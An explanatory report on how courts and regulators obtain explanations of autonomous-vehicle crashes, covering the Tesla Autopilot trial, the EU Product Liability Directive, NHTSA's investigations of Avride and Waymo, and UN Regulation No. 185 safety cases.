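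The plaintiffs had two other theories about the design. One was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed McGee to use it on Card Sound Road. The other was that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly, by checking for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of ownership. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. For both theories, the design documents and these older records mattered more than data from the last few seconds before the crash.

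### The explanations a court needs

Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, distinguish two kinds of explanation that courts need. The first is an account, after the event, of how the system operated and what caused the harm, which people who are not experts in autonomous systems must be able to understand. The second, which they call a second-order explanation, covers what users were told before and during the system's operation. Courts may also need to know what the manufacturer told certification bodies and regulators.

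The snapshot contributed to the first account. For the second, the jury had to consider much more than the crash. Whenever McGee switched on the steering function, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard warned him that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. But a Tesla commercial had described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had repeatedly praised Autopilot's abilities. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving but expected it to stop for a parked car.

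A record of warnings does not show what drivers understood. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Outright misunderstanding was uncommon in that group, but McGee's testimony suggests that a driver can know the general rule and still expect too much of the car in a particular situation.

Buiten and colleagues say that an injured person suing a producer normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A claim against a user generally requires proof of fault and causation. The table matches these elements to records and to the evidence in the Florida case.

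| Element | Records that could prove it | The evidence in Benavides |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the design | Crash data, design documents, test results and failure rates across the fleet | The car detected the Tahoe but did not brake, and it allowed Autopilot on an unsuitable road |
| Defect in the warnings | The manual, on-screen messages and the log of alerts | The manual contained warnings, but the judge thought they might be hard to find on the touchscreen |
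| Fault of the user | Pedal, steering and alert logs, phone records, and what the user had been told | McGee was speeding and looking for his phone |
| Causation | A time-stamped log, and tests that change one factor at a time | An attentive driver could have avoided or softened the crash, but the sides disputed whether a different Autopilot would have kept him attentive |

Causation was difficult to establish because it depended on what McGee would have done under different controls, which no log can show. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she could not know whether he would have handled his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. But she thought the stricter controls Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because they would probably have suspended his access to Autopilot by then.

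An ADS has no inattentive driver to account for, so the replay test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed could answer more of the question. Buiten and colleagues are more cautious about such methods because current techniques do not satisfactorily separate causes from correlations. They also point out that a court could decide the case without knowing exactly what happened, by considering whether the manufacturer had tested the system for the place where it was operating or had marketed it responsibly.

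In their view, a manufacturer should not escape liability by saying that nobody knows why its AI acted as it did. They want manufacturers to explain how they dealt with unpredictable behaviour, and suggest that courts might count it against a design if a reasonable alternative would have been easier to explain. That would give companies a reason to build in explanations before any crash. But unless courts also compared safety, it could penalise a safer system for being harder to explain.

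Tesla argues that the dispute over its data had nothing to do with whether the car was defective and turned jurors against the company. After the jury had heard the evidence, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed the company's "consciousness of guilt". Cummings later told the press that she thought the jury understood the punitive damages to be for covering up data. If the appeals court agrees with Tesla, the plaintiffs could face a new trial partly because they told the jury so much about the missing snapshot.

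### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union deals with missing evidence through rules on the burden of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A car sold earlier generally stays under the 1985 directive, even if it crashes years later.

The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but the new directive makes this easier in several steps:

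- Claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over relevant evidence at its disposal.
- If the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
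- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely. The directive's recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

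The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, so they are milder than the ruling the Florida plaintiffs wanted, which would have prevented Tesla from contesting the defect at all. The plaintiffs' request failed on the question of bad faith. The presumption for failing to disclose does not require bad faith, so a negligent search could be enough to trigger it.

Even under the directive, the Florida plaintiffs would have had trouble relying on the presumption. Until their experts recovered the file, Tesla's statement that it had no snapshot looked true, and a court can hardly penalise a company for withholding something it does not appear to have. Once the file was recovered, Tesla might have argued that the plaintiffs had the evidence and no longer needed the presumption. The directive sets no general deadline for disclosure, so national courts will have to decide when late disclosure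 counts as a failure to disclose. The presumption would also have covered only the defect, not the dispute about McGee's attention.

Member states must have national legislation implementing the rules in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Claimants in neighbouring countries could therefore have different rights to the same manufacturer's data for a while.

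The directive covers defective products, so it does not help someone who claims a driver or operator was at fault. Buiten and colleagues discuss a separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed for fault-based claims but withdrew in 2025.

### Trade secrets and cost

Manufacturers object that disclosure exposes trade secrets. That objection is reasonable for source code, training data and internal test results, which could help a competitor build a rival system. A snapshot of one crash reveals far less. The plaintiffs' expert could read it without Tesla's help, although companies may reasonably want to protect the definitions needed to interpret every signal.

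Courts can protect secrets without keeping them from the injured person's experts. The new directive lets courts restrict access to documents, and it limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. Courts can also require a party to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Such a power could have helped in Florida, where the plaintiffs complained that Tesla had supplied data in an "unsearchable and unusable format".

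Confidentiality may keep other victims from ever learning what a case revealed. Bloom issued her order on the missing data under seal. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. If it had accepted, the public might have learned much less about the snapshot. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company confidentially settled another suit, over a Model S that hit a fire truck in California in 2023. A judge could protect the design documents in such a case while letting safety regulators see the crash data.

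The cost of searching for data is a stronger objection to a request for years of design records than to a request for one crash file. Tesla's system was built to receive and index snapshots, so finding one should normally be cheap. The search in Florida became expensive because the index failed and Tesla did not find the file by other means. The plaintiffs needed lawyers, specialists and several hearings to get it, which made sense in a case worth many millions of dollars. Someone with a broken wrist could not have paid for that. Even under the European directive, a court may order less disclosure for a small claim, because disclosure must be proportionate.

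A rule could reduce both sides' expenses by requiring manufacturers to preserve the crash file and give the police a readable copy soon after a serious crash. The injured person's lawyers could then get it without relying on the manufacturer to search its servers years later. But neither this rule nor the European presumption for withheld evidence would produce data the car never recorded, and if manufacturers only had to disclose the data they have, they might record less.

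## Waymo, Avride and the US safety regulator: crash reports first, questions on request

The plaintiffs in the Florida case had to sue Tesla before they could demand its crash data. NHTSA can order a company to answer without suing first. It normally gets an explanation in steps:

1. The company files a short report on each crash.
2. Staff in NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation notice a pattern in the reports, or hear of a problem some other way, and open a preliminary evaluation.
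3. They send the company an information request, a numbered list of questions with a deadline.
4. NHTSA closes the evaluation or begins a deeper engineering analysis, or the company files a recall. For a self-driving fleet, a recall usually means a software update and a public report describing the defect.
5. If NHTSA doubts that the fix worked, it can open a recall query.

A company must report what happened in a crash soon afterward, but it may not have to explain why it happened until NHTSA asks.

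### What a crash report contains

The reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers physical impacts on public roads if the automated driving system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. It also covers crashes that the car contributes to without making contact.

| Deadline | Which ADS crashes |
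|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000, or less if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |
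| The 15th of the month after new information arrives | Crashes from the first row, if the company learns something materially new about any of nine listed items |

Under the earlier version of the order, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Cruise faced these deadlines in 2023. Companies now have five days, which gives them time to check their facts, but NHTSA may hear of a dangerous fault four days later. The tenth-day update is no longer required, so NHTSA relies on the company to recognise that it has learned something new. The current order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA's May 2026 notice on renewing it describes the same five-day and monthly deadlines.

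Most of the form covers the time, the road, the weather, the car's movement before the crash, the damage, the injuries and the airbags. None of these fields requires the company to give a cause. A company can give one in the narrative, a free-text field, but it can also ask NHTSA to keep all or part of the narrative confidential. The only other fields it can ask to keep confidential are the version of the driving system and whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. These three fields would help an outsider most to work out why a car crashed. NHTSA still sees them, so the redactions affect researchers, journalists and injured people.

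One Avride report from June 2026, republished in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), shows how little the other fields explain. The car was changing lanes on a Dallas street in clear weather, with a person in the driver's seat, when it and a passenger car collided. Nobody was hurt. A reader cannot tell from those entries which car moved into the other.

Outsiders can at least check the entries against the order. Platform Aeronaut lists a July 2026 Avride report as monthly, although an airbag deployed in the other vehicle, which normally requires a five-day report. The reason may be innocent, such as a late discovery or a wrong entry, but readers have a specific discrepancy to ask about.

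### Avride: 16 crashes and a recall

Avride's cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas with an operator in the driver's seat. The company opened the service to the public on 3 December 2025, and its crash reports soon began to accumulate.

NHTSA opened an evaluation of Avride's cars on 6 May 2026. The agency's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. Staff had watched video of every crash and seen the cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for traffic ahead or for vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which describes how the cars drove but not what in the software made them drive that way.

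The information request followed on 26 June, and Avride answered on 7 August. To prepare its answer, Avride reviewed the crashes along with its records of near misses and disengagements (when the system stops driving and a person takes over). Crash reports would not include those records. On 13 August the company's safety team identified a defect, and its safety board decided the same day to report it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed on 19 August, covers 223 vehicles.

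According to the filing, the ADS could veer or merge into the next lane without yielding or leaving enough room, and with so little warning that the operator might not be able to prevent a collision. The filing attributes this to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This is barely an explanation, because it doesn't identify any input that led to a bad lane change or anything that would have prevented one. Nobody could therefore run the replay test of Doshi-Velez and colleagues on it. The description of the fix is more informative. Avride restricted sideways movements and which lanes the car could enter, and stopped it from changing lanes when the system identified a possible conflict.

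Avride had finished installing those updates on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its evaluation. The company had therefore fixed the behaviour more than three months before formally calling it a defect. A company has to report a defect only once it decides that one exists, so it can fix a problem long before explaining it.

The filing also gives the number of incidents NHTSA cited as 21, whereas NHTSA's document gives 16. More importantly, it covers only sideways movements, although NHTSA had also described cars failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects. The Dallas lane-change crash reported in June involved software numbered RC-03-27, apparently a version just after the last of the three updates, RC-03-26. The other driver may have been at fault, but NHTSA would need to examine crashes like this one before accepting that the updates worked.

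### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo robotaxi driving around such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The car hit nobody, so the standing order did not require a report.

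NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for opening an evaluation on 17 October. The agency correctly inferred from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had probably occurred. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company had paused service at the times when children board and leave buses.

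#### What NHTSA asked

The formal questions came on 3 December, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), with answers due by 20 January 2026. The letter contains 12 requests, many with a long list of parts. Among other things, NHTSA wanted:

- the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate how often the cars failed
- all video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
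- the same scenes with the car's planned path, its predictions of where others would go, and everyone's speed drawn alongside
- a "brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or possible violation, with further views of the system's perception and planning if the video did not make the behaviour clear
- the causes and failure mechanisms, and every relevant change to the software since March 2020.

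NHTSA was requesting a full explanation. In the terms of the IEEE draft standard, it asked for both the reasons behind decisions and the tools to see them. But Waymo could provide these only if it had kept the data, and the order on crash reports gave the company no reason to save video of a car that passed a bus without hitting anything.

#### What Waymo answered

Waymo's fullest public explanation is its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no problems around stopped buses until a software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on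 to clear the way.

This explanation is much better than Avride's. It identifies the mistaken prediction, the rule that made the car move in response, and the change that triggered the error. An engineer could also test it by replaying the scene with the earlier prediction software and seeing whether the car stayed put. The public can't run that test, but NHTSA could ask for the result.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. Its engineers found the behaviour in October while looking into a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

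#### The violations after the fix

The Austin school district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo reassured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, but by January that could no longer explain violations. School Transportation News reported that Waymo and the district ran tests with buses, and that an Austin official counted two or three more violations afterwards.

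The NTSB began its own inquiry, which includes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

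The recall explanation does not fit this incident. The NTSB gives no sign that the car had decided it was blocking anyone. The car moved after the assistant gave it a wrong answer. Both explanations may be true, for different incidents, but fixing the first cause would not fix the second. The assistant's mistake is also only part of the explanation, though it would be easy to stop at the nearest human error, as in Tempe. Investigators still need to know why the system had to ask, what the assistant could see, and why the car accepted the answer while its own cameras presumably still showed the bus.

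The NTSB is also investigating a 25 March incident in Austin, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the public cannot tell how many that is, because NHTSA withheld the total. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging but weak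 evidence, since schools close for the summer and police do not cite every violation.

### How long the explanations took

| Step | Avride's lane changes | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|
| First known event | December 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| How NHTSA found out | Crash reports | News reports, then a school district |
| Evaluation opened | 6 May 2026 | 17 October 2025 |
| Information request | 26 June 2026 | 3 December 2025 |
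| Software fix installed | 27 April 2026 | 17 November 2025 |
| Cause made public | 19 August 2026 | 10 December 2025 |
| From first event to stated cause | About eight months | 79 days |

Waymo published a cause sooner, even though it had no crashes to report. A television station and a school district with cameras on its buses supplied the evidence. Few other kinds of near miss are documented this way. A car that passes too close to cyclists might do so for months before anyone collected the cases.

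The 79-day figure also makes the process look faster than it was. More than 13 months after the first event, NHTSA was still asking what had caused the later ones.

### Santa Monica: an explanation nobody had to ask for

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

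Waymo told NHTSA the same day, according to NHTSA's opening document, and filed the compulsory report on 28 January, the last day allowed. NHTSA opened an evaluation that day into whether the car had been careful enough so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo said in a public statement that the car had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo added that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

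Waymo's researchers have published a model of this kind called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. It estimates when such a driver would respond, based on how quickly a situation becomes surprising, and then simulates the braking. This driver is more attentive than most real ones, so the comparison is demanding in that respect.

The model sets a less demanding standard for speed. By rough arithmetic, if both drivers start at 17 mph and brake equally hard, responding about a quarter of a second sooner reduces the impact speed from 14 to 6 mph. But if the slower-responding human had been driving at 10 mph, the same arithmetic shows that they would have stopped before reaching the girl. The model, as Waymo used it, therefore supports the claim that the car reacted quickly. It cannot show whether a careful person would have approached a line of cars outside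 a school at 17 mph, which is closer to what NHTSA wants to know.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms part of Waymo's account. The investigators had video from the car and a school surveillance camera, and they too give 17 mph as the car's speed before braking. The limit there was 25 mph, but the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The preliminary report doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone or at impact.

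To check the 14 mph figure, an outsider would need to know when the girl first became visible, how long the model's driver took to respond and how hard that driver braked. NHTSA asked Waymo for video and for an explanation of the car's decisions, in nearly the same words it used in the school bus case. The text of the public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers.

Waymo's voluntary account was still useful. It came within five days, used words a parent could understand, and disclosed the collision, unlike Cruise, which had hidden the dragging. But Waymo chose the comparison, and a company is more likely to publish a simulation when the result is favourable.

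### The case for judging fleets by results

Explanations are useful only if they reduce injuries, and a regulator can count injuries directly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, began the recall announcement by claiming that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's wider figures, which cover 127 million miles without a safety driver up to September 2025: 80 percent fewer crashes causing injury, 91 percent fewer causing serious injury, and 92 percent fewer injuring pedestrians.

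If those figures are roughly right, holding such a fleet back until its operator can explain every odd manoeuvre would lead to more deaths. Human drivers cause far more harm, and nobody requires them to explain their braking. Crash counts also include trips nobody thought to ask about, and they don't depend on how persuasively a company explains itself.

The school bus case strengthens this argument. Waymo's explanation was clear and plausible, and the company based its fix on it. NHTSA came to doubt the fix because it counted incidents before and after the update. An explanation of a defect is in effect a prediction that removing the cause will end the behaviour, and only results can confirm that prediction.

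People disagree about what Waymo's crash record should be compared with. Researchers at Hunter College in New York calculated that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and more than three times in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. These findings don't necessarily contradict Waymo's, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers generally, while the Hunter researchers used professional drivers in one city. New York's slow traffic may account for some of the difference. A fair benchmark would match the roads, the hours and the definition of a serious crash. The standing order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles their fleets drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from those reports alone.

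### What the crash counts cannot answer

The school bus defect caused no collisions, so it would not have changed Waymo's crash rate, and Peña's figure about pedestrians did not cover it. Comparisons with human drivers do not show whether such a defect exists either, because a fleet could do better than people and still have a fault that its engineers can find and remove. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January, and five of them had human drivers. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall.

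No self-driving fleet has yet driven enough miles to measure how often it causes very rare harms, such as deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.5 deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles. A fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below that average.

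Some failures are rare because the circumstances that cause them are rare. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo changed its operations that day and later filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on the basis of this one encounter. One case is too small a sample for statistics, but understanding why the car had not treated the water as impassable was enough to show that the failure could happen again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, of cars that could drive at speed through freeway construction zones.

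Software updates are even harder to assess with crash statistics, because each one partly replaces the driver whose record the figures describe. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has one injury crash per million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the fleet would have about eight crashes the next week instead of four, but an unchanged fleet would also have eight or more by chance in about one week in 20. For crashes that happen once in 50 million miles, doubling the rate would mean about four in six months instead of two. Nobody could distinguish that from bad luck, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then. Vehicles running Waymo's August release began passing school buses within days of its wide deployment in mid-September, and the company found the reason by examining individual events.

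Average safety figures don't explain a particular crash to the person injured in it. The girl in Santa Monica may have been safer near a Waymo car than near most human drivers. Her parents could accept that and still want to know whether the car that hit her should have been going more slowly.

### Emergency scenes and the planned rules

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes him calling this "a functional insufficiency". The agency planned meetings by the end of July to hear how companies would solve the problem. It named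 no companies or incidents, and *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) notes that it specified no penalties.

Morrison asked for solutions rather than reasons. That makes sense for a problem that firefighters can see for themselves, and a fleet-wide demand is quicker than evaluating each company separately. But a car might block an ambulance because it failed to recognise the siren, because it recognised the siren but had nowhere to go, or because it was waiting for a remote assistant, and each cause needs a different fix. After the school bus recall, NHTSA has good reason to ask which cause a proposed solution addresses.

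NHTSA also plans rules on how an ADS must perform (RIN 2127-AM99). In a July interview published in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said the agency would first seek comments on the "behavioral competencies" a self-driving car should have and on tests to measure them. NHTSA had not yet proposed a rule at the time of the interview, and it aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency's other notice that year, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), covers exemptions for commercial deployment.

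Morrison wants objective standards, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. Such a test could establish that a car stops for a school bus and stays stopped, without anyone explaining how. But Waymo's cars might well have passed it in July 2025 and failed in September, after an update to the software that predicts what other road users will do. Manufacturers would have to repeat the tests after every such update for the results to apply to the software on the road.

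## UN Regulation No. 185: explaining the system to auditors before and during use

Under the UN's new rules for self-driving vehicles, a manufacturer must explain why it believes its system is safe, let an authority examine that explanation, and keep checking it against what happens on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. NHTSA, by contrast, hopes to write a pass-or-fail test.

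### Two texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. The two texts share a technical core. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals, while a GTR is a template that each country decides whether to put into its own law.

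The 1958 agreement suits type-approval systems, such as those of the EU and Japan, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether authorities that merely receive another country's approval also needed the required expertise. Britain's delegate answered that only the authority granting the approval needed it. A country could therefore have self-driving cars on its roads whose safety case none of its own officials had examined.

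Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the 1958 agreement gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote.

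The GTR needed no further step after the vote. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in the 1998 agreement should now start their own rule-making, and any that decides it cannot adopt the text must tell the forum why. UNECE recorded China's delegate saying in January that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detail. China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs gives its starting dates as 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types.

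In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks afterwards. The GTR has no force there unless NHTSA writes a rule based on it.

### What the manufacturer has to explain

The January 2026 draft's general standard required an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation commented on that draft of the GTR section by section in its submission to NHTSA. Negotiators later changed several provisions, including those on fallback and data recording (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026), but the main stages remained.

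| Stage | What the manufacturer explains | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Who is accountable for safety, how the company finds and controls risks, and how it manages suppliers | Audit the system |
| Test environments | Why results from simulation, test tracks and public roads are reliable | Assess the tools and methods |
| Safety case | What the system does, how its design deals with hazards, and why the evidence supports each safety claim | Review the case and run its own tests |
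| Service on the road | How the vehicles perform, what went wrong and why | Compare the reports with the safety case |

An audit of the management system examines the company more than the car. At Uber in 2018, an auditor would have found no safety division and no formal safety plan. But according to the Alliance, the draft GTR left the auditors' qualifications unclear and did not specify how often they should return or whether other countries would accept their findings.

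The simulation rules are more detailed, and in some cases cover the qualifications of the people who build and run the simulator. The Alliance thinks authorities should judge the simulator's output instead. This is reasonable, because an auditor can compare simulated results with real ones. Suppose a car stops 4 metres shorter on average in simulation than in the same braking test on a track. Any simulated near miss with less than 4 metres to spare could then be a collision in reality, however well qualified the staff are.

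The safety case brings the results together as claims, arguments and evidence. The draft required an independent reviewer for it but didn't specify whether that person had to come from outside the company. The authority then assesses the case and may run confirmatory tests, including on public roads, but each country can decide whether to use this power. The Alliance also found no time limit for the authority's decision, no process for settling disagreements and no right of appeal.

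The draft required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. An auditor who asked Cruise how its cars met such a rule would have learned that they were designed to pull over after a side collision, which would have been reason enough to question the design. An audit can cover the design and the company's reasoning about risk, but explaining why the car in the Cruise crash mistook it for a side collision requires that car's log.

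### One claim, worked through

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its system yields to pedestrians at unmarked crossings. An auditor cannot check this until the company says where the claim applies and how often the system may fail. An auditor could check a claim such as "On roads with speed limits up to 30 mph, by day and night, the system fails to yield in no more than one in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross." The argument for this claim has four steps, and the claim holds only if every step does.

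| Step | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows where people may cross | Checks of its map against surveyed junctions | Roadworks or a new bus stop changes where people cross |
| It detects the pedestrian in time | Track tests with dummies in daylight, darkness and rain | A parked van hides her |
| It predicts that she will cross | Recorded encounters and simulations | Real people behave differently from the ones in the tests |
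| It slows down and waits | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | The tyres are worn |

The prediction is the step most likely to fail. At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to respond and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it needs 6.7 + 13.4² / (2 × 3), or about 37 metres, to stop. It must decide to yield about 2.7 seconds before it would otherwise reach the crossing. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 3.8 metres in that time, which is more than the width of a typical lane. She may still be on the pavement when the car has to decide, so the system has to both detect her and judge from her position and movement whether she is about to step out.

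Simulation can test that judgement many times. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A run of 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below one in 10,000.

But the calculation is valid only if the simulated pedestrians are a fair sample of real ones. If the company built them from recordings of people who waited for a gap, the simulation will have too few people who step out while looking at a phone. Behaviour may also change after launch. Once local people learn that these cars always stop, some will step out sooner, and the recordings will no longer match how people cross the street.

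Road data should prompt a review of the claim when this happens. Suppose the fleet has 20,000 such encounters a day, or 140,000 a week. At the claimed rate, the fleet would fail to yield about 14 times a week. If the company counts 30 failures in a week, it should doubt the claim, because chance alone would produce 30 or more in fewer than one week in 5,000 at that rate. A single failure that injures someone should also prompt a review, whatever the weekly total.

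The cars cannot count every failure themselves, because a car that never detected a pedestrian will not record that it failed to yield to her. The company would need people to review a random sample of video, and it should investigate outside complaints, such as those from the Austin school district about Waymo's cars. It should also reopen the claim whenever it changes the prediction software, without waiting for failures, because Waymo's school bus problem began with such a change.

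### Reporting once the vehicles are in service

Most of those 30 failures would injure nobody, so whether the authority hears about them depends on the reporting rules. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft GTR:

- timely notification of critical occurrences
- short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences
- periodic reports on broader trends.

An annex sets the thresholds. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, they include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance considers both too broad, because someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage might count as injured, and a car full of sensors may need a tow after a minor bump. It would prefer to use the thresholds in NHTSA's standing order.

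Both thresholds also miss failures that cause no harm. If a pedestrian has to jump back onto the pavement to avoid a vehicle, no one needs a doctor and no vehicle needs towing. Unless another category covers the incident, the authority would learn of it only as part of a trend in a periodic report, and only if the company had noticed the trend.

Under the UN approach, manufacturers would have to report "root cause determinations", according to the Alliance. This is an important difference from the American order, as no field in NHTSA's crash form requires a cause. An authority could compare the stated cause with the safety case and see which step of the argument had failed. In the example of the unmarked crossing, a report that "the system predicted that the pedestrian would wait" would point to the third step.

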